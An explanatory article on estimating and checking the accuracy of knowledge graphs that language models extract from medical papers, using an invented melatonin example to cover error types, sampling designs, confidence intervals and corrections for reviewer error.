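As a workable rule, a reviewer can check a link using only a passage and the sentences around it when the link contains a single statement and the text clearly confirms or contradicts it for the same treatment, people, comparison and outcome. Otherwise the reviewer needs the whole paper. No one has tested this rule on a knowledge graph, but it follows from the difference between simple and synthesised answers and from Fok and Weld's two examples.

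| What the reviewer wants to know | What to open |
|---|---|
| Did the nurses sleep longer on melatonin than on placebo? | The passage |
| Did they take 3 mg before daytime sleep? | The passage if it gives both details, otherwise the paper |
| Was longer sleep the trial's main finding? | The paper |
| Did the trial record any side effects or accidents? | The paper |
| Was the trial run well enough to trust? | The paper |

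The question about side effects needs the full paper because a passage can show that the researchers recorded side effects, but not that they didn't. Fok and Weld point out that a route through a maze is wrong if it crosses a wall, but there may still be another way to the exit. Similarly, when a passage doesn't support a link, another part of the paper still might. If a passage leaves the matter open, the reviewer should check the paper before rejecting the link. This would correct many of the false rejections that passages seem to cause.

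This second step is practical. Suppose again that 100 of the 2,000 links are wrong and that reviewers reading passages make mistakes at the derived rates. They would reject about 380 links, most of them correct. At 30 seconds a passage and three minutes a paper, reading every passage and then opening the papers for those 380 links would take about 36 hours, compared with 100 hours for opening the paper behind every link. Reviewers would still miss about 19 wrong links because they would have accepted them after reading only the passage.

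Any AI explanation should come after the passage. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which people who saw an explanation before forming their own view tended to stay close to the AI's answer.

A reviewer can also adapt the two-sided approach by asking the AI for the passage that counts most strongly against a link, rather than for an argument. Researchers haven't tested this, but it would at least give the reviewer evidence to check. For the false link about alertness, the AI should return the words "no change in alertness". For the link about sleep, it might return a table showing that the extra 24 minutes had disappeared by the second week.

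## Which errors AI-built graphs contain and how each one shows

For each main kind of error in a link, the table gives an invented example, the step in building the graph where the error usually arises, and the place where a reviewer can see it.

| Error | Example in the melatonin graph | Step where it arises | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support in the source | "Melatonin → reduces → accidents", from a sentence that only mentions both | Extraction | Passage |
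| Reversed direction | "Melatonin → causes → poor sleep", from a survey in which poor sleepers turned to melatonin | Extraction | Passage |
| Correlation recorded as cause | "Melatonin → increases → sleep duration", from a study that gave nobody melatonin | Extraction | Passage or whole paper |
| Lost condition | The same link, from a trial in which only nurses over 50 slept longer | Extraction | Passage or whole paper |
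| Two things merged | The tablet and the hormone share a node | Matching names | Other links at the node |
| One thing split | "Total sleep time" and "sleep duration" are separate nodes | Matching names | List of nodes |
| One study counted several times | Three papers support a link, but two of them only cite the third | Merging links | Whole papers |
| False or mismatched reference | A link about nurses cites a paper on jet lag | Recording the source | Cited paper |
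| Missing result | No link for a trial in which alertness did not change | Choosing papers or extraction | Nowhere in the graph |

### Errors a reviewer can see in the passage

An unsupported link often comes from text that mentions two things without relating them. In *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to extract causes and effects from 328,839 hospital discharge summaries. To find unsupported links, they checked whether patients with the supposed cause had the supposed effect unusually often. One link ran from chest pain to abdominal pain, but abdominal pain was about as common in patients with chest pain as in those without it. By contrast, hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that liver failure can cause, was 65 times as common in patients with alcoholic cirrhosis as in patients generally.

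The melatonin reviewer has no patient records to compare, but can see that the passage mentions melatonin and accidents without connecting them. Sometimes the model invents the finding. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found seven invented items, 4 percent of the data that Elicit and ChatGPT had put into tables.

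Models also get the direction of a relation wrong. Lan and colleagues compared 4,943 of their links with SemMedDB, a database of relations that other software had extracted from medical papers. The directions matched 73.6 percent of the time; guessing would have given 50 percent. Some of the mismatches must be mistakes in the database, because agreement rose to 79.3 percent for relations with at least ten papers behind them. The figure may also differ for research papers, where findings are worded more carefully than in hospital notes.

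A model's stated confidence is a poor way to detect these mistakes. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested language models on whether one thing directly causes another. Wrong "yes" answers were more common when the true relation was reversed or indirect, and they often came with high confidence. Some of those answers may be defensible, since the tests allowed only one correct diagram for each subject.

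The wording of the passage is more useful. "Nurses who slept badly were more likely to take melatonin" contradicts a link from melatonin to poor sleep, and "was associated with" signals that the study may not have tested a cause. But if a passage reports longer sleep "in the melatonin group", the reviewer needs the methods section to find out whether the researchers assigned nurses to that group or the nurses chose to take melatonin.

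A missing condition is harder to notice because the rest of the link is right. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*, built a graph on diet, exercise, sleep and chronic disease from 170,268 abstracts. Most of the wrong links in their test sample either confused closely related concepts or left out a condition, such as the population studied. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) also warns that links can oversimplify relations that are conditional or involve more than two things.

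A condition on a finding can also be lost when a model writes the synthesis. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models they tested, all since superseded, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in AI-written summaries as in human-written ones.

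A reviewer can find a lost condition by checking each passage for who took what, how much, when, and compared with what. A link is misleading if it omits any of these details that would change the claim. The passage alone won't reveal a missing age limit if the limit appears only in the trial's methods section.

### Errors that need more than one link or paper

When a graph merges a hormone and a tablet into one node, every link at that node may still match its source passage, so a reviewer who checks each link against its passage can miss the error. The reviewer can see it only by comparing the passages with each other.

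Name-matching errors occur in other fields too. *textToKnowledgeGraph* describes a tool that extracts molecular interactions from papers. A separate matching service sometimes supplied the wrong gene name, which made the link wrong even if the language model had interpreted the sentence correctly. *BioMedGraphica* reports a test in which ChatGPT-5 misidentified a drug from its registry number and linked it to leukocytosis, a raised white blood cell count. To catch errors like these, a reviewer has to compare the stored identifier with the name in the passage.

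A reviewer can check whether the software has split one outcome into two nodes by searching the node list for other names for that outcome. A split doesn't make any link false, but someone who looks only at "sleep duration" will miss the trials filed under "total sleep time".

Repeated evidence is harder to find. Suppose that the trial with 32 nurses appears in a journal article, a follow-up article and a conference paper. Kang and colleagues give each link a confidence score from the types of study behind it. A randomised trial has a weight of 0.90, and their rule for combining papers is:

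confidence = 1 − (1 − weight of paper 1) × (1 − weight of paper 2) × …

With one paper, the score is 0.90. If all three count as randomised trials, it rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.999, because the rule treats every publication as an independent source. The number of nurses who took melatonin has not changed. *When More Evidence Hurts* (2026) uses the same rule for a program that builds graphs from medical abstracts. Kang and colleagues excluded review articles, which removes one common source of repetition, and they describe the score as a relative guide, not a formal assessment of the evidence.

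*GraphEcho* (2026) describes a test of whether repetition affects the answers of an AI system that reasons over a graph. The system first receives one piece of evidence for a claim and one against it, then the same two pieces with four restatements of the supporting one. If it favours the claim more often the second time, repetition alone has changed its answer. The paper also cautions that two studies with different document identifiers aren't necessarily statistically independent.

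Repeated citation can make a claim look established. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examines how belief in a type of lung surgery grew. It describes 51 follow-up studies that cited one another heavily, while only two papers in the network cited an article that questioned whether the surgery worked. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced chains of citations back to their ends. Some ended at a document that made the claim without citing anything, and others at one that didn't make the claim.

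In the melatonin graph, a passage such as "melatonin is known to lengthen sleep in night workers" supports the link, but the paper may not have measured that effect. Phrases like "is known to" and "previous studies have shown" are a sign that the reviewer needs to follow the citation to the original data. Three papers that report the same details, such as 32 nurses, 3 mg and 24 minutes, probably describe one trial.

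References can also be wrong, particularly if a language model writes them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the reference details of 931 papers. The models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the references were correct in every field. Some of the incorrect references had a single wrong detail, such as a page number. In others, the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different paper.

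A reference to the wrong paper leaves a link in the graph without its evidence, which is more serious than a wrong page number. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3 percent when software looked up the published record and the model then revised its answer. A graph builder can avoid most of these errors by having software copy the paper's identifier from the file instead of asking the model to write it.

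### Results that are missing from the graph

A result can be missing from the graph because the trial is unpublished, because the search missed the paper, or because the model processed the paper but didn't extract the finding. In Kang and colleagues' sample of 200 abstracts, experts identified 619 links that the model should have extracted. It missed 62 of them (10 percent), many of which were implicit or packed into dense sentences.

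A graph may omit some kinds of results more often than others. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports that AI systems extracted between 85 and 98 percent of the data they should have, and that extraction was less complete for studies with non-significant findings or several subgroups. Suppose ten melatonin trials measured alertness, and three found an improvement while seven found no change. If the graph includes all three positive results but only two of the null ones, most of the results it shows favour melatonin. Some schemas make this worse because they have no relation for "does not change".

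The usual accuracy figures don't measure what a graph leaves out. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) measures the share of extracted links that an evaluator judges correct. This suits projects that need reliable links more than complete coverage, but a graph could score 100 percent and still omit every null result.

The choice of model also affects what a graph contains. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, Xie, Fang and Hu (2026) gave four language models the same 9,978 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy and identical instructions. The resulting graphs had between 20,122 and 45,957 links. Any two of them shared only 6 to 11 percent of their combined links.

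Those percentages exaggerate the disagreement, because a link counted as shared only if both names and the relation matched after standardisation. Two models that extracted the same meaning from a sentence but labelled the relation differently would count as disagreeing. Xie and colleagues also used fast models that do not reason at length before answering, and stronger ones might agree more. Even so, between two thirds and three quarters of each model's links appeared in no other graph. A melatonin reviewer could build a second graph with another model and look for results that appear in only one graph, but both would miss a trial that the original search didn't find. To find such a trial, the reviewer needs a new search that includes the registers where researchers list trials before starting them.

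### How errors add up along a chain

A synthesis often joins several links. The melatonin synthesis might argue that melatonin lengthens sleep, longer sleep improves alertness, better alertness reduces mistakes, and fewer mistakes mean fewer accidents. If each link is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

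About one such chain in five contains at least one wrong link. Kang and colleagues found that 88.2 percent of links were right before automatic correction. At that rate, the chance that every link in such a chain is right falls to 61 percent.

Errors are seldom fully independent. If one paper supplied all four links, misreading it might make them all wrong together. With errors grouped this way, as many as 95 percent of chains could be right. If no chain had more than one error, four links with a 5 percent error rate each would leave 80 percent of chains right. The true figure for links of this accuracy must therefore lie between 80 and 95 percent. Clustering made a large difference in the references that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. Each reference had about eight fields, and 83.6 percent of fields were right. If errors had been independent, only 24 percent of references would have been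 fully correct, less than half the share they found.

A chain of links chosen because it is surprising may be less reliable than an average one. A false link or a wrongly merged node can connect unrelated parts of the graph, and the result may look like a discovery.

Some confidence scores don't account for the number of links in a chain. Kang and colleagues rank chains of up to three links by the geometric mean of the links' confidence scores, so a chain of three links that each score 0.95 also scores 0.95. That is reasonable for ranking, which is how they use it, but a reader who takes the score as the probability that the whole chain is right will be too optimistic.

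### How true links can give a false conclusion

A chain's conclusion can be wrong even if every link is right. A trial of older people with insomnia might show that melatonin lengthens sleep, and an experiment with sleep-deprived students might show that longer sleep improves alertness. Neither study shows that melatonin makes night-shift nurses more alert. The amount of extra sleep may also differ, for example three hours for the students but only 24 minutes for the nurses.

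The problem can arise even within a single population. For example, half of a group of 100 nurses might be short of sleep. If melatonin gives an extra hour only to the 50 who already sleep enough, average sleep rises by 30 minutes. If an extra hour of sleep improves alertness only in the 50 who are short of it, giving everyone that hour would raise average alertness. Both links are then true of the group, yet melatonin makes none of the nurses more alert, because those who gain sleep don't benefit from it.

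Every link in the chain will match its source, so a reviewer can't detect this error by checking links one at a time. The best evidence is a trial that gave people melatonin and measured alertness directly. Without one, the reviewer should compare the people, doses and outcomes wherever two links meet, and treat the conclusion as a hypothesis.

### How accurate extracted graphs have been

When experts check individual links, they usually accept about nine in ten. In Kang and colleagues' sample, 557 of 631 links were right (the 88.2 percent used above). In Xie and colleagues' study, two experts both accepted 138 of 151 links (91.4 percent). Kang and colleagues required a link to be complete as well as correct, whereas Xie and colleagues asked only whether the cited sentence supported it.

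The standard for judging links greatly affects how often experts agree. Xie and colleagues' experts agreed on 55 percent of the first 51 links they judged. With written rules to follow, they agreed on 92 percent of the same links and 94 percent of another 100. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules used to judge the links.

*MedKGent* (2025) reports scores of about 95 percent for how closely AI graders matched two experts who reviewed 2,767 links from medical abstracts. These scores are easy to mistake for the percentage of links that were right.

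Automatic checking has had mixed results. Kang and colleagues had a second language model look for and correct errors. It found 32 of the 74 wrong links and repaired 29. It also flagged 11 correct links and made all of them wrong, so accuracy rose only from 88.2 to 91.1 percent. The AI judge that Xie and colleagues tested was too strict, rejecting 18 of the 48 links that experts had accepted. Lan and colleagues tried to correct the direction of links by checking which diagnosis appeared first in patients' records. Of the 304 links this would have reversed, 204 already agreed with the database, probably because the records show when doctors discovered a condition, not when it began.

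Judging by Kosmos, a system that runs a whole investigation itself, conclusions are less accurate than single findings. Kosmos stores the results of its literature searches and data analyses in a structured "world model", plans its next steps from it, and then writes reports. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report that scientists judged 79.4 percent of 102 statements from three of these reports to be accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for statements from data analysis and 82.1 percent for statements from the literature, but only 57.9 percent for statements that interpreted or combined results.

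The lowest of these percentages is very uncertain because it comes from only 19 interpretive statements, 11 of which were accurate. But the evaluators also noticed that Kosmos tended to overstate its claims, and Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. A reviewer of the melatonin synthesis should therefore check its interpretations with particular care. Kosmos dates from 2025, and newer systems may do better.

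The scientists couldn't see the papers or code that Kosmos had cited. They tried to reproduce each result or find support for it themselves. A true statement with the wrong citation would therefore have passed their check.

### Human errors, and how much error a graph can tolerate

People who extract data by hand also make many mistakes. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, reviewed six studies. In one, error rates ranged from 8 to 42 percent, depending on the outcome and the review. In another, people made errors in about a quarter of items whether they had little, moderate or substantial experience. These rates aren't directly comparable with the accuracy of links, because extracting numbers from a full trial report is harder than stating a relation from an abstract.

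*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by people alone with extraction by a language model whose work a person then verified. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies within six systematic reviews. The error rate was 11.0 percent for people alone and 9.0 percent with the model, and the rates of major errors were similar, at 2.7 and 2.5 percent. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study. These results are a good argument against holding AI to a standard that people don't meet, but they don't show how accurate the model's output was before a person checked it.

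Errors in the data don't always change the conclusion. Mathes and colleagues cite a study of systematic reviews from one group in Cochrane, an international network that reviews health evidence. Half of the reviews contained errors, and all of these errors changed the summary figures, but none changed a review's conclusions.

An imperfect graph can also make a language model's answers more accurate. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o open-ended questions with and without facts from DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia. Adding the facts raised the share of supported statements in its answers from 55 to 73 percent. The researchers then deleted links, redirected them or changed their relations. The graph generally kept helping until they had corrupted about half of its links, or about 40 percent when they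 replaced relations with similar but wrong ones.

Kang and colleagues found that a graph built by a language model improved answers to medical questions. On 521 questions about lifestyle and disease, DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73.3 percent correctly with retrieved abstracts and 89.4 percent with the three highest-ranked chains from the graph. The gains were smaller on a general set of medical questions.

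Sui and colleagues' result should reassure the melatonin reviewer only partly. They corrupted links at random, so the errors had no common direction, and GPT-4o probably already knew many of the facts about well-known people and events. Extraction errors can all bias a conclusion in the same direction. Lost conditions make findings look more general, duplicated trials make the evidence look stronger, and missing null results make a treatment look more effective. A much smaller share of such errors could change the conclusion if they affect the few trials it depends on.

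## How many links to check and what the result shows

Checking all 2,000 melatonin links would take about 100 hours, so most reviewers will check a sample and use it to estimate how many links in the whole graph are wrong. This estimate will be too low if reviewers miss errors in the sample, but they can correct it if they measure how many they miss.

### What 200 random links can show

Suppose a program picks 200 of the 2,000 links at random, and reviewers mark 12 of them as wrong. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the best guess for the whole graph is 6 percent, or 120 wrong links. A different 200 links might have contained eight errors or 17, so the reviewers should also give a range. A good choice is the Wilson interval, which runs from the centre minus the margin to the centre plus the margin:

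centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here p is the share of links marked as wrong (0.06), n is the number checked (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The centre is 6.8 percent and the margin is 3.4 points, so the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent, or about 70 to 200 wrong links in the graph. If the team had decided beforehand to accept at most 5 percent, this sample wouldn't show whether the graph met that limit.

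A simpler formula, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly when errors are rare. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, show this with a graph in which 10 percent of links are wrong. If someone checks 30 links and finds no errors, the Wald interval has zero width, as if the graph were certainly perfect, while the Wilson interval allows an error rate of up to 11 percent. In repeated simulated checks of a graph with 1 percent wrong links, the 95 percent Wald interval contained the true rate only 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent for the Wilson interval.

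According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a nominal 95 percent Wilson interval can contain the true value as little as 89 percent of the time in very small samples, though its coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the target. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes a method that is quick to calculate by hand, which Agresti and Coull introduced in 1998. The reviewer adds two wrong links and two correct ones to the counts, then uses the Wald formula. With an adjusted count of 14 wrong links out of 204, this gives 3.4 to 10.3 percent, almost the same as Wilson.

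When reviewers find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of links checked, or 3 percent for 100 links. This is called the rule of three. If 3 percent of the graph's links were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones in a row would be 0.97 to the 100th power, or just under 5 percent. The melatonin graph could therefore still have about 60 wrong links after a sample of 100 turned up none. To lower the limit to 1 percent, reviewers would need to check 300 links without finding an error.

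The table shows what different samples would cost and reveal if reviewers marked 6 percent of the links as wrong each time.

| Links checked | Marked as wrong | Time at three minutes each | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2.5 hours | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| 100 | 6 | 5 hours | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 200 | 12 | 10 hours | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 500 | 30 | 25 hours | 4.2% to 8.4% |

Checking the first hundred links narrows the range much more than checking the next hundred. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the graph, so the last interval is slightly too wide for a graph of only 2,000 links.

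The size of a graph makes little difference to how many links a reviewer has to check. Marchesin and Silvello measured how many checks it takes to estimate a graph's accuracy to within five percentage points. The average was 116 links for a graph with 1,860 links and 131 for one with more than 101 million, when about 90 percent of the links in each were correct. A fixed rule such as "check 5 percent of the links" would therefore require too few checks for a small graph and far too many for a large one.

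### Correcting for the errors that reviewers miss

The share of links that reviewers mark as wrong depends on their detection rate, s, and their false rejection rate, f, as well as on the share that are wrong:

marked rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true error rate:

true rate = (marked rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the melatonin reviewers catch 40 percent of wrong links and reject 2 percent of correct ones, the rates derived earlier for people who checked answers with AI explanations. Since they marked 6 percent of links as wrong, the true error rate would be (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.40 − 0.02), or about 10.5 percent. The whole graph would have about 210 wrong links instead of 120.

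The same case is easier to follow in counts:

| | Wrong links | Correct links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as wrong | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Accepted | 12 | 176 | 188 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The reviewers catch 8 of the 20 wrong links and reject 4 of the 180 correct ones. The total of 20 is 10 percent rather than 10.5 because the table rounds to whole links. If the team deletes all 12 marked links, 12 of the remaining 188 are still wrong, or 6.4 percent, which is slightly more than the error rate the reviewers reported.

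The estimate is very sensitive to the false rejection rate. With a detection rate of 40 percent and a marked rate of 6 percent, the estimated true rate is 15 percent if the false rejection rate is zero, but 5.6 percent if it is 4 percent. The simplest remedy is for someone to read the full paper behind each of the 12 marked links, which takes 36 minutes at three minutes each. If the reader finds the four false rejections and confirms the other eight errors, the marked rate falls to 4 percent and the false rejection rate to zero, so the estimate becomes 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 10 percent.

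The formula gives a negative answer when reviewers mark fewer links than their false rejections alone should produce. With a false rejection rate of 2 percent, for example, they should mark about four of the 200 links even if every link is correct, so the answer is negative if they mark only three. The estimate is then taken as zero, but the sample is still compatible with some links being wrong. The formula is no use if the detection rate is close to the false rejection rate, because the reviewers are barely distinguishing wrong links from correct ones.

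An AI checker can also estimate a graph's overall accuracy well while misjudging many individual links. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026), four language models judged links from memory. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, estimated that 88 percent of the links in a graph of sports facts were correct, close to the true figure of 91 percent, but it caught only 43 percent of the wrong links. The estimate was close because the wrong links it accepted, about 5 percent of the graph, partly cancelled out the correct links it rejected, about 8 percent. On a more varied graph, another model estimated an accuracy of 47 percent when the true figure was 85 percent. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could read the papers, but a team that uses an AI checker still needs to measure how often it accepts wrong links and how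 often it rejects correct ones.

Even with perfectly known rates, applying the correction to the ends of the Wilson interval for the sample of 200 gives a wide range for the true rate, about 4 to 22 percent. If reviewers instead caught 90 percent of wrong links and rejected no correct ones, they would mark 18 of the 20 errors in the sample, and the range would be about 6 to 15 percent. The less careful reviewers would need to check nearly four times as many links to get an equally precise estimate. Checking more links also wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about their detection rate.

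### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

The team can measure the reviewers' detection rate by planting known false links, called seeded errors, among the real ones. A colleague who won't be reviewing falsifies 50 links and mixes them with the 200 sampled links. If reviewers mark 20 of the 50 as wrong, their detection rate is 40 percent. The colleague then excludes the planted links when calculating the graph's error rate.

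The colleague should check each link against its paper before changing it. If the graph shows melatonin increasing alertness but the trial found no change, replacing "increases" with "does not change" would correct a real error, and reviewers who accepted the changed link would seem to have missed a planted one.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough detection rate. The Wilson interval for 20 caught out of 50 runs from about 28 to 54 percent. With the marked rate still at 6 percent and the false rejection rate at 2 percent, this uncertainty alone means the corrected error rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 16 percent. Separate detection rates for each kind of error would be even rougher. If ten of the planted links left out a condition and reviewers caught four of them, the interval for that kind of error would run from 17 to 69 percent.

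Planting errors also makes errors more common. With 20 real errors and 50 planted ones, 28 percent of the 250 links would be wrong. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers may catch a larger share in this sample than in the graph itself. To keep planted errors to 5 percent of the links, the team would have to mix the 50 with 950 other links, nearly half the graph. A practical compromise is to plant a few in each session and combine the results, though the detection rate may change as reviewers get tired or learn what to look for.

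The planted errors also need to be about as hard to notice as the real ones. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tried to make its artificial errors hard to find. Language models read 623 machine learning papers, listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine them. A fresh copy of the same model then discarded errors that seemed too easy. Finally, the model searched each altered paper for the error, and the researchers threw out any error it found. Only 7 percent of GPT-5's errors survived these filters, compared with 39 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

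Human checkers then looked at errors from 59 papers. They judged 97 percent of GPT-5's errors and 90 percent of Gemini's to be real scientific errors. Most of the others restated an assumption or limitation from the paper. A team that plants errors in a graph should likewise have someone confirm that each is false, because reviewers would be right to accept a planted link that is still true.

The best of five models found 39.1 percent of the errors in *FLAWS* when it could list up to ten suspicious passages per paper. That figure would probably have been higher if the researchers hadn't filtered out the easy errors. Similarly, a colleague who plants only very subtle errors in the melatonin graph will underestimate the reviewers' detection rate, and the correction will then make the graph look worse than it is.

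Artificial errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. In the study by Marchesin and colleagues, the four language models caught 77 to 94 percent of the wrong links in a graph with artificial errors, but 43 to 78 percent in the sports graph, where the errors were real. The graphs covered different subjects, which may account for some of the gap, and people may not show the same pattern. If the melatonin reviewers catch 40 percent of planted errors but only 30 percent of real ones, the true error rate is about 14 percent, not 10.5.

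The alternative is to use errors that occurred naturally. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 published papers and kept only those that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. A graph team could do something similar on a small scale by checking one part of the graph very carefully, saving the wrong links and planting them uncorrected among the links other reviewers will check. These errors are realistic, but they include only those that somebody noticed. If the careful check found mostly reversed directions and lost conditions, the colleague can also write new errors of those kinds in similar proportions.

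Before anyone uses the graph again, the team must remove every planted error. It is safest to plant the errors in a copy of the graph and keep a list of them in a separate file. If the team has to use the working graph, it should delete the planted links by their identifiers, restore the originals and confirm that the graph again has 2,000 links. The team must also rebuild anything the software produced while the false links were present, such as summaries or link weights. The reviewers should see the list of planted errors, because people in the earlier word-list experiments often remembered a planted word as one they had heard.

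### Estimating the total from two reviewers

If two reviewers check the same links independently, the team can estimate the total number of errors without planting any. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that is also the share they found of all the errors, their 10 must be half of the total:

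estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them, the reviewers found 16 different errors, so about four should remain undetected. The estimate changes a lot with the number of errors that both reviewers found. Five shared errors would give a total of 24, and eight would give 15. The reviewers should confirm every error against the paper before making the estimate, because a correct link that only one of them rejects makes the total too high.

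The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first found it. This is doubtful when both have worked from the same graph. Suppose that the 200 links contain 40 errors. Half of them look odd in the graph, such as a link from melatonin to increased jet lag. The other 20 look plausible, such as a link from melatonin to increased alertness, and both reviewers accept them without opening the papers. The first reviewer finds 12 of the odd errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The formula again gives a total of 20, which leaves out the 20 plausible errors.

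AI checkers can also miss the same errors. Son and colleagues ran each language model eight times on the same papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found an average of 18.4 percent of the errors per run. If every error had been equally easy to find and the runs had been independent, four runs together should have found about 56 percent. They found 37.8 percent, so the runs found the same errors more often than they would have by chance. The model found none of the errors that involved duplicated figures, which made up 27 of the 91. Applying the two-reviewer formula to two runs of o3 would have missed this whole category.

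The estimated total can also be too high if the reviewers tend to find different errors. For example, a sleep specialist who looks for implausible findings and a statistician who looks for misread numbers may find few of the same errors, even if together they have found nearly all of them.

To make the estimate more trustworthy, one reviewer can start from the papers and write down what each passage supports before looking at the link, while the other checks the links in the usual way. The first reviewer is less likely to miss an error that the graph makes seem reasonable. If all the reviewers worked from the graph, the team should treat the two-reviewer estimate as a minimum.

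### Sampling by paper, by importance and by chain

Much of the time spent checking a link goes to opening the paper and finding one's place. Suppose this takes two minutes per paper, and checking each link in an open paper takes one minute. A random sample of 200 melatonin links would be spread over about 113 papers and take about seven hours, even if the reviewer sorted the links by paper first. Checking five links from each of 40 papers, also 200 links, would take less than five hours.

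Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, proposed sampling links in groups that share a subject, because a reviewer who has identified a person or gene once doesn't have to do so again. They report that their best methods cut checking time by up to 60 percent for a fixed graph and up to 80 percent for one that changes over time. Later studies by Marchesin and Silvello group links the same way. The studies assume that identifying the subject takes 45 seconds and checking each link takes 25 seconds. For a graph built from papers, grouping links by source paper is more useful.

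In the version these studies recommend, the program first picks papers, giving a paper with 20 links twice the chance of one with 10. It then selects at most a fixed number of links from each chosen paper. The estimated accuracy of the graph is the average of the chosen papers' accuracies. If every paper had the same chance, that average would give too much weight to papers with few links.

Links from one paper are less informative than the same number of links from different papers, because one misread table can make several links wrong at once. Marchesin and Silvello adjust for this with the design effect:

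design effect = 1 + (links per paper − 1) × ρ

ρ measures how alike links from the same paper are. It is zero if errors are scattered at random and one if each paper's links are either all right or all wrong. With five links per paper and ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 1.2, so 200 links give as much information as about 167 random ones. With ρ at 0.2, they give as much as about 111. A random sample of 111 links would take about four and a half hours, so grouping would no longer save any time. The reviewers should estimate ρ from their first few papers before they choose a plan.

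Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, tested these methods on graphs that people had already checked, sampling links until the estimate was within five percentage points. For a graph with 85 percent of its links correct, they needed an average of 182 links and 3.45 hours when they sampled links at random, and 222 links and 2.55 hours when they sampled them in groups.

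The same paper replaces the Wilson interval with a credible interval, which combines the sample with an assumption about which error rates were likely beforehand. Given that assumption, there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate lies inside a 95 percent credible interval. People often wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way. If all rates are equally likely beforehand and 100 links contain no errors, the interval's upper limit is 2.9 percent, close to the 3 percent given by the rule of three. The method tries three neutral assumptions and uses whichever gives the shortest interval. It reduced checking time by up to 47 percent compared with the Wilson interval, in a test with a 99 percent interval and a graph that had almost no errors. The saving was much smaller in most other cases.

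Knowledge of similar graphs can further reduce the number of links to check. In one example, an analyst who knew that two similar graphs were 80 and 90 percent accurate had to check an average of 63 links instead of 222. Marchesin and Silvello warn that a poor assumption can mislead. The melatonin team might reasonably use the results from last year's version of its graph if it has only added a few papers, but not if it has changed the language model that extracts the links.

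A random sample also treats every link as equally important. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 links support the main conclusions of the synthesis. A random 200 would include only about ten of them. The team could instead check all 100 and a random 100 of the remaining 1,900. If 15 of the important links and 5 of the others are wrong, the estimate for the whole graph is:

(100 × 0.15 + 1,900 × 0.05) ÷ 2,000 = 5.5 percent

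Counting 20 errors in 200 links would give 10 percent, which is too high for the whole graph because the important links make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the graph. The team should report the 15 percent error rate for the important links separately, because it better indicates how reliable the conclusions are than the overall rate does.

An AI system can help choose the groups without judging the graph's accuracy. Marchesin and colleagues had the four language models vote on every link, grouped the links by how many votes they received, and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Only human judgements counted towards the estimate, so bad votes could waste some of the reviewers' time but couldn't bias the result. The average number of links people had to check fell from 116 to 54 for the sports graph, but only from 224 to 195 for the more varied graph, because the models'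 votes did not predict well which of its links were correct.

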